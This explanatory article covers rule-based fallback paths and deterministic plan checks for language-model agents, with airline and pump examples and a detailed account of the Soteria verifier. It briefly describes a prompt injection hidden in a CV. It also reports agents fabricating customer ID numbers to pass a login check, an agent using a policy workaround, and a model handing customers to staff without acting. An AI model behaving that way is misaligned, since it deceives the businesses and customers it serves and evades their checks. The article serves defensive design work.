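# Keeping a rule-based fallback path in systems that use language models

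## What a fallback path without a language model is

A fallback path is a second way of doing the essential part of a job, for use when the normal way fails. In software built around a language model, the fallback can consist of forms and hand-written rules, with no language model. An airline that keeps its old cancellation form running behind a new chat assistant has such a path, even if nobody planned it as one.

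Besides a fallback path, engineers often add ordinary code that checks the model's output before it affects a booking, a bank account or a machine. Discussions of "deterministic safeguards" often conflate this check with the fallback path, but they protect against different failures, and a system can have either one without the other.

### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The scores come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that models of this kind learn from data instead of hand-written instructions. Training adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections until its outputs improve, so no line in the finished model contains, for example, an airline's refund rule.

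An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it take actions such as looking things up, changing records, and sending messages. It acts through tool calls, which Anthropic describes in *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models. The developer gives the model a list of operations and the inputs each one takes. The model outputs the name of an operation and its arguments in a structured format. The developer's program then runs the operation and returns the result to the model as more text. This process repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

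So the model never touches the booking database itself. Some ordinary code always sits in the gap, and the open question is whether that code checks anything or simply runs whatever arrives. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer normally sees it only afterwards.)

A hypothetical airline's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day to cancel, change or refund bookings. Its rules come from the airline example in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' actions. Before cancelling, the assistant must confirm that the passenger has not already flown any part of the trip. It may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. It must look up the refund amount in the reservation, so that it cannot make one up.

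Fixed forms and rules could handle 60% of the airline's requests, or 6,000 a day. The passenger picks a booking and presses "cancel", and the code looks up the flight status and counts the hours. The other 4,000 requests need a language model or a person to read free text. For example, a passenger might want to move two of the four people on a booking, or explain at length that a funeral has changed the plan.

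### Why nobody can specify the output in advance

Two separate problems hide behind the complaint that language models are unpredictable, and the easier one gets most of the attention.

The easier one is repeatability. The same request can produce different outputs on different occasions, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) separates an intentional cause from an unintentional one. The intentional cause is sampling. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the program picks that token with probability

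$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting. As *T* falls towards zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, so a temperature of zero ought to give the same text every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that this can happen. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. This unintended variation occurs because servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the model's scores for possible next words. When the lab switched to calculations that do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

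Language models can therefore be made repeatable, but they run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% on SGLang, LMSYS's own serving software. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't make it repeatable, and may no longer be able to change the temperature setting. Anthropic's interface rejects every temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site.

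Even if the airline pays for a model that is deterministic in the usual sense, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the input and the stored state are the same, its output is still hard to predict. Nobody can list every sentence that passengers will write, or inspect the model's connections and tell what it will output for a sentence that no one has tried. The airline has to run the model to find out, and a slightly different wording may give a different result. By contrast, anyone can read a line of code that permits a cancellation if the hours since booking are 24 or fewer, and know the outcome for every booking the airline will ever take. The line might be the wrong policy, and it would then be wrong every time, but the airline can find that out before a passenger does.

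### Two parts that people confuse

Part (a) of the design is deterministic code that sits between the model and the outside world. It runs on every request, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Rules can constrain a model loosely or strictly. Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step processes, gives a loose example in its recipe *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. A model sorts users' posts into "safe", "review" and "block", and then a few lines of code change the verdict to "block" if the post contains contact details or a banned word. He et al. go further by testing each proposed tool call against written rules and blocking any call that would break one. *SafeRun* (2026), which plans training for runners, is strict. The model only translates the runner's request into a specification, and a conventional solver enforces the safety limits. In a strict version of the airline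 assistant, the model would write a typed plan (a list of permitted actions whose arguments have declared types), and a checker would accept or reject it before anything ran.

None of this helps when the model is down. In Soteria, a language model still picks each next action, so without one the checking code has nothing to check. SafeRun's solver would still work but would have no specification to solve.

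Part (b) is a second path that needs no model. An airline can have this without part (a). Suppose it lets its agent issue refunds without any checks, but keeps the old web form online. If the model's supplier has an outage, passengers can use the form, and most will barely notice. But the form can't stop a cleverly worded email from leading the model to issue a refund of several thousand dollars.

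### Three arrangements

Given a path with a model and a path without one, a designer still has to settle which requests go where.

In a model-first arrangement, every request goes to the model, and rules take over when it fails. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes a word-guessing game for phones that ended up this way. In the first design, a small on-device model generated whole puzzles. After five days of malformed output and words of the wrong length, the design changed to take words from curated lists and have the model write only three short hints, with a deterministic routine as the fallback when it failed. *SIGMA* (2026) applies the arrangement to traffic signals. In its simulation, the model fails with probability *p*, and the controller then switches to a configuration that doesn't use the model's advice on priorities. Average performance is (1 − *p*) times the full system's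 plus *p* times the reduced system's, so it declines gradually as failures become more frequent. The simulation makes the generous assumption that the controller notices every failure. The Simplex architecture, an older and related arrangement from control engineering, has a simple verified controller take over from a complex unverified one.

Some backups of this kind keep the program running but do not perform its task, so they are not fallback paths. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a planning system, two malformed outputs in a row trigger a fixed default action. In one test problem the action is to listen, and in another it is a scan that does nothing.

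Rules can also go first, with the model handling only what they cannot. Home Assistant, an open-source system for controlling household devices, works like this by default. Its older voice assistant uses a predetermined list of commands and no AI. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives "Turn on the kitchen light" as an example of what the older assistant handles, while a remark that it is dark in the kitchen goes to a language model. The developers chose this order mostly for speed. It also keeps the rules in use all day, so a broken rule is likely to show up quickly.

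In the parallel arrangement, both paths process the same request and the system compares the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) studies equipment monitoring, where a formula turns sensor readings into an anomaly score and a language model writes a diagnosis. Among 1,600 diagnoses, the paper counts 20 safety-critical cases in which the score was above the alarm level but the model reported low or medium severity. It proposes escalating automatically when the score is high and the reported severity is low. Running both paths takes more computation, and the comparison works only for requests that the rules can process, but it can catch wrong answers from a model that is running normally.

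### Failover to another model

All three arrangements differ from failover, which means switching to another copy or supplier of the same kind of component. For example, LiteLLM, a program that sends requests to models from many suppliers, lets a developer list models to try in order if the first returns any error. This setting is called "fallback", and using the same word for both causes a lot of confusion.

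The word "fallback" can also describe a switch from one language model to another, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards would reroute higher-risk queries to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did this to keep people from misusing Fable 5's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. An automated check on everything the model reads, including files and search results, triggers the switch. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause it, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* points out.

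Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that only a refusal by the safety check triggers the switch to the weaker model. If Fable 5 is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer's program receives the error. If the weaker model is overloaded, the refusal stands. This is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it would not help an airline keep its system running during an outage.

A system can fail over to other language models first and then to a different mechanism. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translator that tries other language models and then machine translation, for which it reserves ten seconds of its time budget. It marks machine-translated text so that the reader's program can tell it apart from the translation the reader asked for. Modern machine translation usually uses a trained neural network too, so this last resort is a different mechanism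 but not a rule-based one.

For the airline, assuming that the rules really do cover their 60%, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Requests reaching a model on a normal day | Requests served on a day when the main model is down |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, rules as backup | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Rules first, model for the rest | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Both in parallel | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Failover to a second model | 10,000 | 10,000 if the second model works, otherwise none |

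The order in which the airline uses its two paths affects how much ordinary traffic a model handles, but not how many passengers the airline can serve in an outage. Failover to a second model looks better than any of these arrangements in the last column, unless whatever stopped the first model also stopped the second.

### Three claimed benefits

Advocates claim that these designs improve auditability, availability and containment. Auditability and containment depend mainly on part (a), and availability depends mainly on part (b), so an airline that builds only one part should not expect the benefits of the other.

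Availability is the simplest to state. It is how many more requests the airline would complete in a year because it has the rule-based path. Oliveira's results are somewhat encouraging, but they come from one developer's five-day project with two small models, in a game where a poor hint does no harm. The airline's gain depends on how often its model is down and whether the form still works when that happens.

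Temporal claims that every decision can be audited because the log keeps the model's original verdict and reasoning next to the rule that overrode them. This is persuasive for decisions where a rule was applied. But if the model's verdict stood, the log only has the model's own explanation of it, which an auditor can't rerun. A year later, the airline's records might not be enough to establish why it refused a particular refund.

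Containment concerns a model that is working but has been misled. This usually happens through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the paper that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so developers may never eliminate the problem. He advises putting more of the effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The argument is strong, but it is design advice without measurements. In the worst case for the airline, a passenger's email gains full control of what the model writes,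 and the question is which refunds, cancellations and changes the surrounding code will still carry out.

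## Deciding what must keep working without the model

Before writing any rules, a designer has to decide which jobs the rules should do, because they usually can't reproduce everything the model does. The jobs that are easiest to program are not necessarily the ones that are essential during an outage.

### Going through the functions

Deciding what must keep working without the model is easier for one function at a time than for a whole system. A function is one job the system does for someone, such as cancelling a booking. The procedure has four steps.

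1. List the functions, including any that other programs perform using the model's output.
2. For each function, write down what happens if it is unavailable for a minute, for an hour and for a day.
3. Write down what happens if the function acts wrongly while it appears to be working.
4. Choose what should happen when the model fails. The function can stop in a safe state, continue with a reduced service, or have no fallback and disappear until the model returns.

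A safe state is one in which the system can stop without causing harm. Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it stops in a safe state, and "fail-operational" if it continues with reduced service. Stopping safely takes some design work, because the system must not leave a job half done. Having no fallback avoids that work, but it suits only functions whose loss would be no more than a nuisance.

The answers can differ a lot between systems, and even within one. A hypothetical pump that fills a town's water tank from a well offers a comparison with the airline's assistant. The full tank holds enough water for eight hours of average demand. A language model reads the weather forecast, electricity prices and the operators' notes, and proposes when the pump should run.

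| Function | Lost for a minute | Lost for an hour | Lost for a day | Acts wrongly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: cancel within 24 hours of booking | Passenger tries again | A few passengers miss the deadline | Many miss the deadline | Passenger loses a trip they wanted | Reduced service: web form |
| Airline: pay a refund | No effect | No effect | Complaints | Money goes to the wrong person | Safe state: hold refunds in a queue |
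| Airline: change a flight leaving today | Passenger tries again | Some miss their flights | Many miss their flights | Passenger turns up for the wrong flight | Reduced service: form, plus staff |
| Airline: add a personal note to the confirmation | No effect | No effect | Plainer emails | An odd email | No fallback |
| Pump: keep water in the tank | No effect | No effect | Taps run dry | Tank empties or overflows | Reduced service: level switches |
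| Pump: cut the power if the well runs dry | Possible damage | Ruined pump | Ruined pump | Ruined pump, or a needless stop | Safe state: hard-wired cut-out, with no model involved |
| Pump: run when electricity is cheap | No effect | Slightly higher bill | Higher bill | Higher bill | No fallback |

The length of an outage matters for cancellations because of the airline's 24-hour rule. A one-hour outage hurts only passengers whose deadline falls within that hour, while a 24-hour outage covers the deadline of everyone who booked in the 24 hours before it began. The airline could extend the deadline after any outage, which would remove most of the harm without a fallback path. Designers tend to overlook remedies like this because they require a policy change instead of new software.

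A passenger can wait a day for a refund, but money sent to the wrong person may never come back. So the airline can hold refunds while the model is down, and should focus on checking them while it is up. In general, a team can use the columns about loss to decide whether a function needs a second path, and the column about wrong actions to decide whether it needs checking code.

A safe state can have a time limit. Switching the pump off protects it indefinitely, but after about eight hours the town has no water. A designer therefore has to write down how long each state stays safe. The reduced service here is cheap. One switch starts the pump when the water falls to a low mark, another stops it at a high mark, and the town pays somewhat more for electricity.

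Staff can also provide a reduced service. The airline's forms can't handle the 4,000 free-text requests that arrive each day. If each request takes a member of staff six minutes, a day's requests take 400 hours of work, or 50 eight-hour shifts, which is too many people to keep on standby. But if only 300 of the requests concern flights leaving the same day, those take 30 hours of work, or about four shifts, and the other 3,700 can wait. The airline then needs a way to pick out the urgent requests without the model, such as asking for the booking number and looking up the departure date.

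### What official texts ask for

The most direct official advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, dams and power networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because a model can make up plausible but false information that operators might then act on.

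For the pump, this advice keeps the model away from the dry-well cut-out. The table leads to the same answer for a different reason: the damage could happen before anyone noticed the model's mistake. The example is somewhat ahead of normal practice. According to CISA, plants typically use language models in their business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

The agencies ask owners to have failsafes that return any process using AI to traditional automation or manual operation. They also ask owners to set their own thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit.

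Other advice from CISA helps with the first step of the procedure. The agency recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. It also suggests asking suppliers whether a product can run without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can turn off its AI features. An operator might learn, for example, that the "manual" mode of a new pump controller needs the same cloud service as the automatic mode.

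The agencies' request for a failsafe on "any" process is broader than the procedure above, which lets unimportant functions stop working without the model. The difference is small for the pump, because the level switches replace the cheap-hours schedule as well. The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgement, and the agencies do not support it with measurements of how much harm such failsafes prevent.

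ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report from two international standards bodies, is a more technical text for engineers who design safety equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The report favors a design that can tolerate a failure over one that relies only on better AI. One design it describes has a non-AI backup, either a simpler controller or a "null action" such as switching off the power. These correspond, respectively, to the reduced service and the safe state in the table.

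The report also classifies AI by how well engineers can verify it and by how much it can affect safety. Deep-learning models tend to fall into class II, where engineers can fill the gaps in existing standards with extra methods, or class III, where they can't. A large language model probably belongs in class III. According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for using class III AI in or near a safety function, except at usage level D, where separation and limits on behaviour keep the AI from affecting the safety function at all.

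The pump's model could easily fail to qualify for level D. If it ran the pump for too long, it could draw down the well and make the cut-out act more often. This resembles the report's example of level C, an AI that changes how often a safety system has to respond. To qualify for level D, the town would probably need ordinary code that rejects schedules with too much pumping before they reach the pump.

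TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should set some. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, Part 1 will include requirements for non-AI functions that keep an AI-based system safe. The examples are to come in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft in April 2026.

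European Union law comes closer to a legal duty. *Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one way to comply, but providers can choose another.

The backup can be a second copy of the same AI. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, illustrates redundancy with a system that flags possibly false complaints made to the police. The system runs in several data centres, so that a failure in one doesn't interrupt it. This failover would help with a fire or a power cut, but every copy would misjudge the same complaint in the same way. AESIA asks providers for ways to fail safely, but not for a path that works without AI. A cheaper design, based on the four steps, would have the police accept complaints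 during an outage and the system assess them the next day.

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed rules that had been due to apply to many high-risk systems that August. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. Legislators wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late technical standards had made compliance harder than expected.

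The amendment also changed which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as high-risk any AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines safety components to exclude AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, with no bearing on safety, but to include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

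The airline's booking assistant is therefore almost certainly outside Article 15. The pump's model is a harder case, since it may well be covered if its failure could leave a town without water. But if independent level switches and a cut-out back it up, the owner can argue that its failure endangers nobody. A backup of the kind Article 15 mentions might then take the model outside the article. It's unclear whether regulators will accept this argument. The Commission's draft guidelines seem to leave room for it, since McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's summary, lists several conditions that a system must meet together to count as high-risk.

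### Whether a second path is worth having

These texts leave most companies free to decide for themselves, and there are good reasons to decide against a second path.

Much of what people use language models for, such as fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program, has no rule-based equivalent. A company would waste its money trying to build rules for the task itself. If the work can't wait, failover to another model is a better investment.

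But a programming agent usually has a good safe state, which is the last working version of the program. The repair can wait or go to a programmer, if the company still has one who knows the code. Some functions around the agent need a path without a model. For example, if a company relies on an agent to repair its website at night, it should also have a script that restores the previous day's version. The script can get the website running again before anyone fixes the bug.

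A second path also costs money, even in a year when nobody needs it. Whenever the airline changes a fare rule, someone has to update and test the form. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year and the model is down for 20 hours a year. The forms serve 250 requests an hour, so they would serve 5,000 during the outages, at $20 each. Most of those passengers could have come back later, though. If only one in ten couldn't wait, the airline is paying $200 for each urgent request. It might do better to extend deadlines after an outage and pay a few people overtime to answer the phone. The pump is an easier case, because level switches cost little and without them an outage would leave the town with no water.

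The airline can justify a fallback more easily if the rules already exist. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before turning to something more complex. A company that adds a model to an older system usually has such a capability, and keeping it costs less than rebuilding it later. If the forms also handle their 6,000 requests on ordinary days, their upkeep is already a normal operating cost, and using them during outages adds almost nothing to it. The objection is strongest for a new service that relied on a model from the start and whose users can wait.

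Rules may do a worse job than a strong 2026 model, and even the Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the back-up without AI "suboptimal". This hardly matters during an outage, because the airline can't use the model anyway. The form only has to be better than an error message, or than a second model if one is available.

The number of requests the forms can serve matters much more when the system switches to the rules because the model seems to be doing badly. Suppose the model handles 97% of requests correctly, and a false alarm sends 500 requests to the forms. The model would have handled 485 of them correctly, but the forms can serve only 300, so 185 fewer passengers are served.

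The threshold for switching to the rules should depend on how well they do the same job and how serious the model's mistakes are. The form handles plain cancellations correctly nearly every time, so even a small drop in the model's accuracy justifies switching. Free-text requests are different because the form can't handle them. If the model does badly on those, the airline has to send them to staff, or keep using the model and check its proposals more strictly.

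Falling back to rules can sometimes endanger people. If an operator's note mentions a burst pipe, the model can propose stopping the pump. The level switch responds only to the falling water, so it keeps the pump running and adds to the flooding. In such cases, manual operation is a safer fallback than automation if someone is on duty.

Limits that apply all the time can also cancel out the model's advantage. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, simple limits may restrict an AI component so much that it mimics the limiter, making it pointless to add. For example, if ordinary code keeps the town's tank between 70% and 90% full, the model can move at most 1.6 hours' worth of pumping to cheaper times of day. With limits of 30% and 95%, it can move up to 5.2 hours' worth, but a breakdown when the tank is at its lower limit would leave the town with 2.4 hours of water instead of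 5.6. Whether the cheaper electricity is worth that risk depends mostly on how quickly a repair crew can get to the pump.

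## Writing the plan language and checking each plan

Code can enforce a limit on a model only if it can parse what the model proposes. A simple program can compare the number in a "refund amount" field with the price in the booking, but no program can reliably tell whether a paragraph of English promises a refund. A team that wants to check plans must therefore first design a small language for the model to write them in.

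### From a request to a typed plan

The developers do most of the work before any passenger sends a request. They list the permitted actions, and the executor cannot do anything that isn't on the list. They give each argument a type, such as text, a time or one of a few fixed reasons. They also write a contract for each action, with a precondition that must hold before it runs and a postcondition that should hold afterwards. Part of the list for the airline's assistant might look like this:

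| Action | Arguments and types | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | Booking number (text) | The number has the right format | Returns the price, flights and time of purchase |
| Check nothing flown | Booking number (text) | The booking exists | Returns true if the passenger has flown no part of the trip, otherwise false |
| Count hours | Two times | The second is not earlier than the first | Returns a number, zero or more |
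| Cancel booking | Booking number (text), reason (from a fixed list) | The booking exists | The booking's status is "cancelled" |

A contract covers one action at a time, but company policies often specify the order of actions. For example, whether a cancellation is acceptable depends on what the system checked beforehand. So the developers also write rules about sequences of actions, such as "look for flown flights before cancelling".

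Each request then goes through the same steps.

1. The model reads the request and the list of actions, and writes a typed plan.
2. A parser confirms that the plan fits the schema, a formal description of the allowed fields and their types.
3. The plan checker tests every action's precondition.
4. The plan checker tests the whole plan against the sequence rules.
5. If the plan passes, the executor starts work. If it fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. After that, the system should decline the request or pass it to a person.

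Some serving software enforces the schema as the model generates a plan. Before each token, it sets the probability of any token that could not lead to a well-formed plan to zero. The output then always parses, but this only takes care of step 2, because a well-formed plan can still contain a wrong value, such as a $9,000 refund on a $90 ticket.

### A cancellation plan that fails the check

He and colleagues work through one such plan in detail for Soteria, the system that supplied the airline's rules. In Soteria's plan language, a plan is a graph. Its nodes are stages of the job, and its links are actions, each with an optional condition called a guard. Every route through the graph ends in success or a deliberate stop.

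A passenger asks to cancel a booking, and the model drafts this plan:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Count the hours since the passenger made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise stop, because the policy doesn't permit the cancellation.
4. Cancel the booking and finish.

The plan looks sensible and uses only permitted actions, but it never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The rule it breaks is

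$$\forall c\in\text{Cancel}\;\;\exists f\in\text{NoFlown}:\quad f\prec c\;\wedge\;f.\text{booking}=c.\text{booking}\;\wedge\;f.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

In words, every call *c* that cancels a booking must come after a call *f* that checked the same booking for flown flights and returned "true".

To test this without running anything, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls that each route through the plan would make. Let *C* be the list of cancellations on a route and *F* the list of flown-flight checks, both numbered from zero. The rule becomes a verification condition, a statement that must be provable at the end of every route:

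$$\forall i<|C|\;\;\exists j<|F|:\quad F_j.\text{step}<C_i.\text{step}\;\wedge\;F_j.\text{booking}=C_i.\text{booking}\;\wedge\;F_j.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

On the route that stops at step 3, *C* is empty, so there is nothing to prove and the condition holds. On the route that ends in a cancellation, *C* has one entry and *F* has none, so the condition fails because no *j* is smaller than zero. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, reports the failure. Soteria then rejects the plan before any tool has acted on the booking, and sends the model the rule that the plan broke.

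The repaired plan needs both the missing check and a branch that stops if the passenger has flown. Without that branch, the plan could reach the cancellation even when the check returns "false", and the condition requires "true" on every route to the cancellation.

Soteria proves two other things about each plan. One is that every call meets its precondition:

$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\;\Rightarrow\;P_a(v)$$

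Here Σ(*s*) is everything known by the time the plan reaches stage *s*, *g* is the guard on the next action *a*, and *P<sub>a</sub>*(*v*) is that action's precondition for the arguments *v*. The other check is that the plan can't get stuck. In the example, the plan counts the hours and then has two guards, "24 or less" and "more than 24", which cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would match neither guard, and the checker would reject the plan.

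Rules can also restrict where a value comes from. Soteria records which tool results contributed to each variable, so it can reject a plan that fills in a refund amount without using the reservation. But it records only that one value depended on another, so a plan that looked up the price and doubled it would pass unless a separate rule capped the amount.

These proofs cover every possible booking, which testing can't do, but they assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If the flown-flight tool has a bug and returns "true" for a passenger halfway through a trip, the proof's guarantee no longer holds. Soteria compares each tool's result with its postcondition as the plan runs and stops if they disagree. This check catches malformed answers more easily than plausible wrong ones.

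### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline benchmark, 114 from a retail one, and 43 about files, documents and the command line from Toolathlon, a collection of long computer tasks. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail and with three existing guardrail systems. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check actions against written rules.

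Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks carried out without breaking any stated rule, was 100% with all four models on all three benchmarks. The best result for any alternative was 93%. The table gives success rates, which count a task only if the agent completed it and broke no rule. Each cell has Soteria's rate followed by the best rate among the alternatives.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
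|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

The perfect conformance is partly expected because the score counts violations of the same rules that SpecMonitor, Soteria's runtime check, uses to block calls. Rules about what must happen later, such as reading a file back after writing it, are harder to enforce. Blocking one call can't make another happen, so the plan matters for these rules.

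On the retail tasks, the agent with no guardrail had the highest success rate among the alternatives to plans for three of the four models, so blocking actions without offering another route tended to prevent more successes than it saved. Plans helped even the strongest model, Opus 4.6. Without a plan, it often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a person instead of making the change. It took the required action in only 57% of the retail tasks that called for one, but always took it when a plan named the action.

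Soteria's higher success rate than AgentSpec's on the airline test is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini than the table suggests. When He and colleagues repeated the test five times with that model, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight to save money, Soteria's average success fell to 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 55.3%), while AgentSpec's was 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%). The gain in success could be noise, although the gain in conformance (100% against 91.2%) probably isn't.

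Soteria's results are weakest on Toolathlon. Opus 4.6 with no guardrail completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Soteria completed 18.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. Many of them are good habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file to it, so a user might reasonably prefer to have more tasks finished.

Conversations also cost more, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents with no guardrail. For the hypothetical airline, the difference would add $940 a day if the model handled all 10,000 requests, or $376 if forms handled the 6,000 easy ones first. Soteria often saved money on Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan each. With Opus 4.6, the cost per task fell from 97 cents to 43 cents.

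### Why checking the plan was not enough

He and colleagues also tested Soteria on the airline tasks by adding its parts one at a time. Sub-plans are prewritten, verified procedures, such as "cancel" or "refund", that the model can combine.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations, success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations, success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with no checking | 13, 44% | 27, 32% |
| Plan checker added | 10, 46% | 24, 32% |
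| Sub-plans added | 12, 50% | 22, 38% |
| SpecMonitor added | 0, 60% | 0, 62% |

The plan checker removed only three violations per model. Unverified plans can't explain most of the remaining violations, because 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed every check within eight attempts when sub-plans were used. Without sub-plans, 38 of 60 passed. The remaining violations probably occurred because the executor in these tests was a language model that received the plan as guidance and could depart from it. The runtime check prevented them because it applies to the model's actions, regardless of the plan. The experiment didn't test SpecMonitor without a plan, so the plan's contribution to the final success rate is unknown.

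Soteria has a strict mode for cases where departures from the plan are unacceptable. A model still proposes each call, but Soteria runs only the calls that the plan allows at that stage, and it uses only fully verified plans. In the normal mode, if no plan passes in time, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on SpecMonitor. Strict mode can block harmless calls. Suppose a passenger asks to cancel one booking and look up another. If the model tries the lookup when the plan has reached the cancellation stage, strict mode blocks it. The results above all come from the normal mode.

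A developer can go further than strict mode and run the repaired cancellation plan with ordinary code instead of a model, because each stage has only one thing to do and the plan already names the arguments. This eliminates departures from the plan, but it also removes the ability to recover from unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error that the plan has no branch for.

Agents often struggle to recover when a system blocks their actions one at a time. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 airline and retail conversations with two fairly small open models in *The Verifier Tax*. In the guarded versions, a second copy of the model reviewed each action and sent bad ones back for revision. The reviewer intervened in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings fewer than 5% ended with the task completed safely. After a block, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost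 none of the harder retail tasks. Checking also at least doubled token use.

We can't learn much about deterministic checks from these figures, because the reviewer was a language model and the system ran the last proposal anyway after three rejections. But the agents often made up a customer's identity number to get past the login step, and a deterministic rule that the number must match the result of an earlier lookup would block this every time. Soteria's airline rules include a similar rule for bookings.

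### The rules themselves need checking

Somebody has to turn the company's policy into formulas. For Soteria, a language model drafted the contracts and rules, and people then corrected them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. He et al. also found and fixed misstated and missing rules while auditing the results. An airline would find its mistakes through the same kind of audit, but the results would involve real bookings.

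Their published list still seems to have gaps. The benchmark's full policy also lets agents cancel business-class bookings. In one test, an unguarded agent upgraded a passenger to business class and then cancelled the trip, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround the policy doesn't permit. SpecMonitor would have blocked that run because the agent never checked for flown flights, but none of the 24 rules forbids the upgrade. Judging by the published formulas, an agent that upgraded the passenger, looked the booking up again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled would conform perfectly.

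The compensation rules have a similar gap. The policy sets $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule accepts either kind of disruption, so paying $100 for a delay breaks no rule. Neither gap is hard to close once somebody notices it, but a conformance score won't expose it, because the score only measures conformance to the rules that were written.

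*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, suggests that models are not yet dependable enough to do this translation alone. It identifies writing specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of models' translations from English into a standard planning language had the right meaning. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Newer models may well translate better, but a person should still read every rule, because a wrong rule affects every request it covers.

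### Other ways to divide the work

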